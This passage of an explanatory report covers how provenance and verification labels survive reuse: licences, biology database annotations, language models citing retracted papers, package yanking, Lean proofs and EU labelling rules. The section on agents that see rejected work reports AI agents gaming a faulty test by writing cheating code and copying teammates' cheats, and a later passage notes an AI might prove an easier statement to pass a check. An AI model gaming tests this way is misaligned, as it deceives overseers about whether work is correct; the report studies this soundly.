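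Some of this loss may be deliberate. Peng and colleagues report that a representative of Keras, a widely used AI programming library, told users that trained models generally don't inherit the licence of their training data. Of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three kept the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research. Developers can reasonably disagree about whether a licence covers a trained model, but errors in the training data can affect the model either way.

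The 2025 study also built a prototype that applies something like the weakest-input rule to licences. It keeps only the licences that are compatible with every input. In 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and applications, it could recommend a valid new licence for the application. Other conflicts could not be resolved this way. For example, a commercial developer has to replace a model that was trained on data restricted to non-commercial use. An "unverified" mark is easier to deal with than such a restriction, since a successful check removes the reason for it.

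### Machine-made entries in biology databases

Biologists have long worked with labels on machine-made information. They can sequence a protein far faster than they can determine its function in the laboratory, so programs predict the function, often by finding a similar sequence and copying its description. Two major resources label these predictions.

UniProt, a protein database, keeps expert-reviewed entries in a section named Swiss-Prot and unreviewed entries by automated systems in a section named TrEMBL. It also gives the source of each statement, so that users can trace it to a publication, a rule or an algorithm (*Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*). The Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, attaches an evidence code to every annotation. Curators assign every code themselves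 except IEA, "Inferred from Electronic Annotation" (*A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology*).

Most entries have the weaker mark. In January 2024, UniProt had 570,420 reviewed entries and about 251 million unreviewed ones, so experts had reviewed roughly one in 440. *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012) tested electronic GO annotations, which then made up more than 98 percent of all GO annotations.

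#### How accurate they are

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 entries for 37 well-studied families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. In three databases that relied mainly on automated annotation, including TrEMBL, average error rates for six larger groups of enzymes ranged from about 5 to 63 percent. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the database they examined most closely, 85 percent of the errors gave a protein a more specific function than the evidence supported.

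These enzymes were probably harder than average to annotate, because each group contains similar proteins that do different things. But high error rates also appear in data later than 2005. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* reports laboratory tests of 122 proteins from a single enzyme class and concludes from them that at least 78 percent of the class may be wrongly annotated.

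Škunca and colleagues covered a much wider range of functions. They took the electronic annotations in a January 2008 release and checked their status in January 2011. They counted an annotation as confirmed if a new experiment supported it, and as rejected if a new experiment contradicted it or the database had removed it. They excluded annotations that had neither new evidence nor a change. Average reliability, the share of the remaining annotations that were confirmed, was 0.52.

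A database may remove an entry for reasons other than error, so this does not mean that 48 percent of electronic annotations were wrong. Annotations that human curators had made without direct experimental evidence had a reliability of only 0.33, or 0.58 with one problematic evidence code excluded. Many users had given these annotations much more weight than electronic ones, but they were only slightly better or even worse.

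The code IEA is a provenance label, and like other such labels it is an imperfect guide to how much review an annotation has had. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* advises users to consider the amount of review as well as the type of evidence. Experts carefully review many annotations that do not come from experiments, while nobody individually reviews those from some large automated experiments. UniProt's "unreviewed" is closer to a status label. The near-zero error rates in most of Swiss-Prot, UniProt's reviewed section, suggest that the label "reviewed" is informative.

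#### Whether users filter them out

Many users act on these marks. Škunca and colleagues cite several analyses that gave electronic annotations less weight or left them out. *PANGEA*, a tool for finding what a group of genes has in common, offers versions of its data without computational annotations. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* used only annotations with experimental codes, and *The state of the human coding gene catalogues* left out UniProt's unreviewed entries. This is better evidence that labels change reuse than anything from AI labels on social media, because these researchers kept marked items out of new work.

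The format of the marks probably helps. A program can select or exclude a fixed code in one line, but it can't reliably do that with ordinary hedging words. Schnoes and colleagues ignored words such as "predicted" and "likely" in their study because the words had no precise or consistent meaning in the databases.

Other users take all the annotations. *Multi-Modal CLIP-Informed Protein Editing* describes an AI training set that drew on both the reviewed and the unreviewed parts of UniProt, and calls their annotations "accurate". Nobody seems to have counted how many users filter. Filtering also removes more of the data where experiments are scarce. Many newly sequenced plant genomes get their GO annotations from similarity to *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists have studied closely, according to *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*. A researcher who dropped every electronic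 annotation for such a genome might have almost nothing left.

#### How errors spread

Programs that copy descriptions between similar proteins can also copy mistakes. In the database that Schnoes and colleagues tracked, almost none of the entries submitted in 1993 for the enzyme families they studied were wrong, but about 40 percent of those submitted in 2005 were. In one case, a protein and 11 very similar ones had the same wrong enzyme name, which suggests that the error spread from one to another, though a program could also have made the same mistake 12 times independently. Proper lineage records would have shown which happened, but the database kept too little information about how each annotation arose.

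Missing lineage also stops corrections from spreading. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the entries they had found to be wrong, three had been corrected and one had had its annotation removed. The database is partly an archive, and its annotations belong to the scientists who submitted them, so its staff usually cannot correct them. Even if a scientist fixes an entry, no record links it to the entries that programs copied from it. A useful lineage system therefore needs someone with the authority to change a derived item, or at least to attach a warning to it.

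Data lineage also needs to include a record of removed items. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* notes that UniProt has been reducing the number of sequences in its main database, but that its archive, UniParc, keeps links to source records that may no longer appear in the main database. Someone who built on a removed entry can at least find out what it was, unlike someone who used the stroke pictures deleted from Kaggle.

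### Where the record ends

A lineage graph covers only the steps that a person or program recorded. PROV allows incomplete records, and in W3C's example the newspaper left out its editorial process. As with lost labels, a gap becomes more likely as the chain gets longer. If a system records 90 percent of steps, a search along a single path reaches an item five steps away only 59 percent of the time.

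Copy and paste is probably the most common gap in lineage tracking. Suppose someone reads a sales figure from the chart in the earlier example and puts it in an email, and a colleague types it into a new spreadsheet. The lineage software records the spreadsheet as a new file with a human author and no inputs. When the AI table turns out to be wrong, the search will miss the spreadsheet and everything made from it. Hedging words and some watermarks survive pasting, but a single number is too short to contain either.

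A lineage graph can show that an AI model was trained on a dataset, but usually not which records each answer depends on. Under the weakest-input rule, one unverified document in the training data would mark everything the model produces as unverified. A developer could instead treat the model as an unreliable step, mark each output as unverified, and clear outputs one at a time, which would at least give people something they can check.

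An organisation can reduce the damage from unrecorded steps by treating anything that arrives without a history as unverified, even if a person appears to have written it. The colleague's spreadsheet would then carry a warning until someone compared the figure with the invoices. But this creates a lot of checking, since most of what people type into a spreadsheet has no recorded history, and it doesn't cover copies that never come back into the system.

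## How language models treat sources marked as unsound

Many people now ask a language model to find sources, summarise them and suggest which to cite, and they may never open the page where the label is. If the model leaves out the warning, the label has no effect on anyone who relies on its answer. Checking that the cited paper exists doesn't help, because the chatbot is "using a real paper, real material", as the medical researcher Weikuan Gu says in MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025).

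A model can fail to mention a retraction in three situations. It may answer from what it learned in training, without consulting a source. It may retrieve a copy of the paper that lacks the retraction notice. Or it may have the notice in the text it is working from and still omit it from the answer. These failures need different remedies, but many published tests do not separate them.

### Answering from memory

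*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2024 test of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, and asked it to rate each paper's quality 30 times on the four-star scale that Britain uses to assess university research. Journals had retracted or withdrawn most of the papers, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or serious criticism elsewhere. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73 percent of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The cutoff date of the model's training data explains little of this, because only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after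 it.

The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable, and only 1 percent called the claim false. This is limited evidence against the model, because a claim from a retracted paper may still be true and the study had no comparison claims from sound papers. But the model also endorsed a claim that rests on a single forged fossil. The claim was about the earliest known species of cheetah and came from a paper retracted in 2012. The model cast doubt every time on three claims about COVID-19, involving ivermectin, face masks and vaccination. Public argument about a topic seems to have influenced the model more than the retraction notice on a particular paper.

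Those prompts contained no question about retractions, so the model might have had the information and not used it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly whether 161 of the same papers had been retracted. The models could not search the web, but journals had retracted all 161 papers before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18 percent of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent. None of the three identified the retractions of 125 of the papers.

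Even correct answers often included invented details. Gemma, for example, attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication, but according to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

The models rarely flagged sound papers. When given only the title and abstract, they did so in about 0.06 percent of their usable answers on a large comparison set. Training had therefore left them with some information about retractions, but too little to be useful for checking references. Suppose 100 of 100,000 references are to retracted papers. At the models' average rates, a check would find about 15 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 57 sound papers. Only about one flag in five would be right, and a reference without a flag would be almost as likely to be retracted as before the check. The result would probably be worse for ordinary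 papers, because Thelwall chose famous ones to give the models their best chance.

False alarms are more common when the author is notorious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. Another 50 were his unretracted papers, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5 percent of those by his namesakes, which suggests that they partly judged papers by the author's name.

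When the team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers described a paper as "worth double-checking" instead of giving a verdict. Metze considers this useless in practice. It seems better than a confident mistake, but it saves no work for someone who would have to check the paper anyway.

### Retrieving a copy without the notice

Searching for sources should help, because a model can then find retraction notices that it did not learn in training. But *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems that generate and test scientific hypotheses cannot discount retracted evidence if the retraction is absent from their context, the text they are processing.

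MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a journal's May 2025 retraction of a paper on breast cancer that had spread to the brain. The publisher's page and PubMed both displayed prominent warnings, but SciSpace, an AI tool for searching and reading papers, still supplied what looked like the original PDF, with no warning. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the paper had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper," which was true of the PDF but didn't tell the reader about the retraction.

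Models that can search more widely can catch retractions that others miss. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay tested several tools on a little-known 2020 paper that its journal retracted a year later. The "deep research" modes of OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, which search the general web, found a Retraction Watch post and mentioned the retraction. Ai2 ScholarQA, which searches academic papers, summarised the study without a warning. It had passed Tay's earlier test on a famous retracted paper, perhaps because other papers in its database discussed that retraction.

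In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots about the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, used retracted papers in 74 answers and recognised a retraction in 46. Grok 3 used them in 69 and recognised a retraction in 32. DeepSeek-v3 used a retracted paper in only one answer, without a warning, but its count was low only because it invented references in 82 answers. ChatGPT and Grok did much better than GPT-4o mini, which never mentioned retractions, but the papers may have been unusually easy to identify as retracted because Yao and colleagues found them by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction".

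*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, is the broadest comparison. It tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, the researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly throughout, and how many it included in its overview or list without a warning.

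| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools that got nothing fully right are the ones designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on their own databases, which they do not regularly update from sources such as PubMed. Under the strict grading standard, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The last column may overstate how well some tools did, because a tool that failed to find a paper scored the same as one that deliberately left it out.

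All of these systematic tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates may not describe the best models in December 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of those models. The most recent evidence is two examples from October 2026. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, and it recommended a paper that a journal had retracted in 2017. For a question about the immune system, the "one authoritative citation" it offered was a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data. McIntosh and Agrawal do not name the model version, and two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the problem had not disappeared.

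### When the notice is in the text

Models can respond strongly to a notice in their input. Thelwall and colleagues found this by accident when they gave GPT-4o mini two retraction notices in place of abstracts. The model gave those papers average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, near the bottom of the scale. The comparison set in Thelwall's later study also turned out to include three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". The three open models were given the full text of these papers and asked directly about retraction, and eight of their nine answers were right.

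Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked for a summary. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's NotebookLM and three research tools all summarised the paper without a warning. Tay found that the systems often didn't mention the stamp unless the user specifically asked about retraction. In those cases the software could apparently read the notice, but the model left it out of the summary. Models that shorten "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" omit a warning in much the same way.

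The same thing happens in search tools. According to Tay, scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant can retrieve a record correctly marked as retracted and still summarise the paper as if it were sound. Undermind mentioned the retraction only when the record had "RETRACTED" in its title. A notice in a fixed, prominent place therefore seems to help, but the tool's designers also have to make the model report it.

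Chauhan points out that language models may have little incentive to avoid retracted sources in automated research, where one model's review often decides which hypotheses another develops further. If the reviewing model scores novelty and clear writing but never checks for retracted sources, a hypothesis built on one will not score lower for it.

### Agents that see rejected work

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, increasingly build on one another's output, so a failed check has to influence the next agent as well as human readers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing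 code that produced the wrong answer, which its instructions forbade.

In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, often with each submission marked "accepted" or "rejected". The table shows how often agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated, depending on what they saw. The rows come from several experiments with slightly different designs, so small differences between rows mean little.

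| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammate's work | 7% |
| A cheat marked "accepted" | 96% |
| An "accepted" cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no mark | 64% |
| A cheat with no mark, plus a teammate's warning in the team chat | 21% |

Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection, which is slightly too pessimistic about the AI reviewer. It approved only one of 172 cheats, and agents copied cheats far less when they came with its verdicts than when they were accepted. But agents who saw these mostly rejected cheats still cheated about five times as often as agents who saw no cheat. In other experiments, where the record simply marked the cheat "rejected", most agents copied it.

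Unlike a label that warns people not to reuse something, a rejection in a record reports a decision about one submission, without necessarily specifying what was wrong or what anyone else should do. In this system, the automatic rule marked honest code "rejected" because it failed the faulty test, so the word did not distinguish cheating from a correct solution.

More specific messages worked better. The warning in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the record contained one cheater and no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second. The closest thing in these experiments to a general caution such as "unverified" was a heading that described the record as "for information only". It lowered the cheating rate of gpt-4.1, an older model, only from 86 to 80 percent. A note that the test was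 faulty lowered the same model's rate to 44 percent, but had a smaller effect on gpt-5.6-luna.

Warnings also worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. With the same warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unmarked cheat, while 82 percent copied an accepted one. This is a reason not to mark work "accepted" until someone has checked it properly.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method and use it to pass the test. This gives them a motive that someone citing a retracted paper usually lacks, since a reader who learns that a medical finding is wrong normally has no further use for it. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how models treat tempting shortcuts, such as unchecked code that appears to work, than to how they treat false claims they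 might believe.

They also reveal a gap in data lineage. In the experiment where Vaid checked this, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a record of copied files would not have linked them to the teammate's cheat. The lineage would need to include everything an agent had read. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread. This could protect agents that arrive later, but it may not help those that have already seen the cheat. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

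Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. How agents treat rejected work probably depends a lot on the model and the task.

### Looking up the status before citing

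A program can look up each paper in a retraction database before citing it, rather than rely on a model's memory or a stamp in a PDF. Retraction Watch's database is free to use. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning a retraction. Consensus then started using retraction data from several sources, and in a repeat test that August it cited five retracted papers.

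A lookup can therefore remove most of the problem quickly, but five of 21 is still nearly a quarter. Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's co-founder, doesn't call its database comprehensive, because accurate entries take manual work and nobody has the resources to cover everything. Publishers also mark papers inconsistently, and labels such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern" can each cover many kinds of problem. A lookup may miss copies posted elsewhere. For uploaded files, Tay recommends that tools extract the paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, and use it to check the paper's status. That check would have caught his stamped PDF even if the model ignored the stamp.

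Deleting every retracted paper from search results also has drawbacks, because some retracted findings are still sound and a historian of science may need a paper precisely because a journal withdrew it. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude or clearly flag retracted papers by default, while general chatbots may do better to show them and say they were retracted.

A lookup also cannot help when a model repeats a retracted finding from memory without citing a source, because there is no reference to check. Labenbacher and colleagues argue that developers cannot remove retracted information from a trained model, and therefore recommend checking answers after the model has written them. That works for the papers an answer cites, but an uncited claim would need its own fact-check. The lookup can also miss a medical review that relied on a retracted trial, because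 the review may have no notice of its own.

A retraction database is little help with unverified AI output because it records only failures. A program would instead need to look for a record of a completed check, and wait if it found none.

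## Labels that inform and labels that block

A program can treat a label as a rule and refuse to use an item until it finds a record of a completed check, but most labels are weaker. An *informing* label shows an item's status and leaves the decision to the user. An *interrupting* label stops users at the moment of reuse and asks them to confirm. An *enforced* label makes the system reject the item whatever the user wants. Reuse goes ahead if the user ignores an informing label, but not if the user ignores either of the other two.

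In the earlier example of 1,000 occasions for reuse, 450 items still had a label after copying, but only 65 labels changed what anyone did. An interrupting label that everyone noticed would raise that to 108, if people understood it and acted on it at the same rates as before. Blocking labelled items would prevent reuse of all 450, but the other 550 would still get through because they have no label. Requiring a record of clearance for every item would stop those 550 too, along with every sound item that nobody has checked yet.

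### Deprecated and yanked software

The difference is clearest in software. Programmers build on *packages*, ready-made pieces of code they download from a public registry. A program called a package manager fetches each package and any others it depends on. Some registries let a package's owners mark a release when they find a serious bug in it.

On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, the mark is a *deprecation* notice. The owner writes a message, which npm displays when a developer installs the release, but the installation continues. Cargo, Rust's package manager, lets an owner *yank* a release. Li, Cogo and Bezemer (2022) describe the effect in *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry*. Suppose a project accepts any 2.5 release of a package from 2.5.1 upwards. Cargo would normally choose the newest, 2.5.6, but if the owner has yanked it, Cargo takes 2.5.5.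 If the owner has yanked every release the project could accept, the build fails.

A yank mostly affects new choices of version. After a successful build, Cargo writes the exact versions it used into a *lock file*, and later builds reuse those versions even if an owner has since yanked one. Developers usually publish an application's lock file, so people who build the application get the same code as before, including the bug. For packages meant for other programmers, developers usually publish only the requirements, so each new user's build looks for a suitable release.

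Use of deprecated releases is common on npm. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) reports a study by Cogo and colleagues in which 27 percent of packages with dependencies depended directly on at least one deprecated release, and 54 percent did so indirectly. Switching to another release was not always easy for developers, since 31 percent of packages with a deprecated release offered no replacement.

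In Cargo, Li and colleagues found that 46 percent of packages had directly adopted at least one yanked release. Cargo normally won't select a yanked release, so most of these packages probably adopted theirs before the yank. Neither this figure nor npm's, which looks better, shows how many developers would have used the releases without the mark, so comparing them reveals little about which system works better. The dependencies that yanking broke are better evidence of how strongly the block restricts reuse. In October 2020, 4,158 releases, or 1.4 percent of the total, had a dependency that Cargo could no longer satisfy, which a warning message could not have caused.

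Both marks are also vague. Owners yank working releases, for example because the version number broke the numbering rules or they have replaced the package. Owners gave a reason for only 5.3 percent of packages with yanked releases. Deprecation notices on npm can likewise mean that an owner has renamed a package or merged it with another. *Towards Using Package Centrality Trend to Identify Packages in Decline* (2021) started with the 1,000 highest-ranked deprecated packages and kept 556 after a manual check for genuine deprecations.

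Most of the notices also don't include an alternative. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (2024) identified 9,173 deprecated packages, of which 8.7 percent listed an alternative. In the accompanying survey, 39.1 percent of respondents knew of an alternative to their own deprecated package, so owners often left out an alternative they knew about.

### Checking reference lists

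A retraction banner on a journal's website only informs readers, while a reference manager, the program researchers use to store and insert citations, can interrupt them as they cite. Zotero, for example, flags retracted papers in a user's library and asks for confirmation when the user tries to cite one. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) describes its database, which then had more than 37,000 entries, as a source for the retraction lists such alerts need. A publisher can go further by checking the reference list of every submitted paper against such a database and holding the paper until the author removes or explains any citations of retracted papers.

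The evidence on retractions doesn't clearly show how these alerts and checks affect citations. The trial that emailed past citers found no effect, but its emails did not reach people as they were adding a reference. Cabanac and Weber-Boer's 13,927 articles from 2024 all got past whatever checks their authors and publishers used, so those checks miss many cases. But the published record doesn't show when an author deletes a citation after an alert, so nobody can count the successes this way. A trial could switch on the alert for a random half of retracted papers and compare later citations between the two halves.

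Few papers would be delayed if the publisher held those that cite retracted work. By Cabanac and Weber-Boer's totals, about 14 in every 1,000 biomedical articles in 2024 cited an already retracted paper. If the publisher's list missed one retraction in nine, as PubMed's flags did, the publisher would hold about 12 of those 14. Authors with a good reason to cite a retracted paper could keep the citation by mentioning the retraction, which few do now.

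The burden is light because the list contains only retracted papers. A publisher that held every paper with an *unverified* reference would hold far more papers, since authors also cite preprints, datasets and web pages that nobody has formally checked. Even with the lighter rule, the publisher needs to repeat the check before publication, because months can pass after submission and a cited paper that passed the first check may have been retracted since.

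### What a proof checker establishes

In mathematics, a program can replace the label "unverified" with a test. No researcher can check every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". With the proof checker Lean, a person or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step against the rules of logic. Lean's creator notes in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that other programs can check the exported proof independently, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

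Lean rejects a proof if any step is wrong. But it accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so a reader also has to check that nothing the theorem depends on contains "sorry".

About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code, according to Xena. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete formal proof at 42 percent. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalisations as they became available. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, puts a "Lean" badge beside each group of papers that has a formalisation. Readers can easily take the badge to mean more than it does, because some of the code leaves out a paper's main theorem.

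None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day had Lean code. A complete formal proof would have exposed the sign error, because the faulty step would have failed. The two dependent papers could not then have used the broken construction as an established result. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. All three stem from one error, and about 55 percent of the manuscripts had no code, so a random error would more likely than not have been in one of those. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

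### What a person must still confirm

Lean establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant.

Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write this in Lean as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and all n ≥ 3. That version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean therefore won't accept any proof of it.

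An error in the other direction is more dangerous because it can make a statement too easy to prove. "Every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because there are no such primes. A mistake in a definition can make an important theorem vacuous in the same way, and Lean will still accept the proof.

Checking the statement is sometimes quick. One of OpenAI's results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in mathlib, Lean's main library, so there is little room to rig it. By contrast, Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib.

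The company Axiom has formally verified the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. Xena argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This argument is reasonable because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. The argument would be much weaker for a theorem that a mistake could make trivial to prove.

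Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a soundness bug that could let a false proof through, which is a good reason to use an independent checker as well.

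On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that many of the papers still lacked some of the necessary checks, but saw no reason to expect failures. So even where the test takes little effort, a result labeled "checked in Lean" can remain partly unverified for weeks because nobody has read the statement.

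### What blocking costs

A block saves the work that people would waste on a bad item, but someone has to check the item and everyone else has to wait. Let p be the chance that the item is wrong, L the loss to each person who builds on it if it is, and n the number of people who want to use it. Let C be the cost of checking it once, and d the cost to each person of waiting. If the check catches every error, and nobody would otherwise have checked, a block is worthwhile when

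C / n + d < p × L

Suppose that 0.4 percent of items are wrong, the share of OpenAI's manuscripts withdrawn within a day, and that building on a wrong one wastes 100 days. Without a block, the expected loss is 0.4 days per person. Suppose also that an expert needs ten days to check an item and that each user loses a tenth of a day waiting. With 50 users, a block takes up 0.3 days per person, so it is worthwhile. With five users, it takes up 2.1 days per person, and they would do better to take the risk. A higher error rate or a quicker check would favour the block. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic generated its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

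Delays can also accumulate along a chain. OpenAI's release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof depends on two other new results from the same release that no one had confirmed when they wrote. A strict block would have prevented the model from using either. As a milder solution, mathematicians can publish a *conditional* result of the form "if A is true, then B is true". Others can then start work on B straight away, and because the doubt about A is part of the theorem, a careless reader is less likely to overlook it.

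A block can also stop the wrong items. Yanks that had nothing to do with a defect may have caused some of Cargo's broken releases. A block that relied on the faulty test in Vaid's experiments would have kept out the honest code and let in code that cheated the test. Any system that blocks needs a way to correct mistakes, such as Cargo's option for owners to undo a yank.

People also have more reason to remove a label that stops them than one they can ignore. Someone who can't put an "unverified" figure in a report can retype it into a new file. Cargo users can still get a yanked release through the registry's download service. Requiring a record of clearance makes stripping the label pointless, but it gives people a reason to claim checks they never made. If the check is automatic, an AI system rewarded for passing it may prove an easier statement than the one intended. In *How to Formalize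 All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI in mathematics but warn against formalising everything as fast as possible. They think a badly done effort would probably do "lasting damage".

Many fields have no easy test for correctness. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, about its attempts at research problems in February 2026, acknowledges that specialised proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A block on AI-written medical advice or legal analysis would usually mean waiting for a doctor or a lawyer. An organisation could automate the easy checks, such as whether the cited papers exist and whether journals have retracted them, and block only items that fail. For the rest, it could use an interrupting label that names the missing check, and reserve expert review for items that many people will build on.

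## What the labelling rules of 2026 require

Labelling laws now make some informing labels compulsory, but they don't require anyone to block reuse. In the European Union, the duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 50*). *Providers*, the organisations that develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, must mark generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect their artificial origin. *Deployers*, which use AI systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

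The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the main aim as reducing deception, impersonation, manipulation and fraud. By that standard, a label can succeed even if people share the item, since someone who passes on a labelled deepfake as a joke knows what it is. But Article 50 also requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, partly to stop them from relying too heavily on the answers. The effect on reuse is therefore a fair test of the rules, as long as it isn't the only one.

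### When the rules apply

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on June 10, 2026 to help companies comply with Article 50, which took effect on August 2. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, had come into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It gave providers of AI systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their systems' output, but did not extend the deadline for visible labels.

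The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the Code by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Luma, whose files contained no machine-readable signal in the September audit of platforms, is not on the list. Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign, but the audit took place during the extension, so Luma may not have been breaking the law. Nobody seems to have published an audit from after December 2, so it is too early to know how much the rules have raised coverage.

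### The exception for reviewed text

Deployers can leave the visible label off a text if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines require someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. The publisher also has to make public who is responsible and how to contact them.

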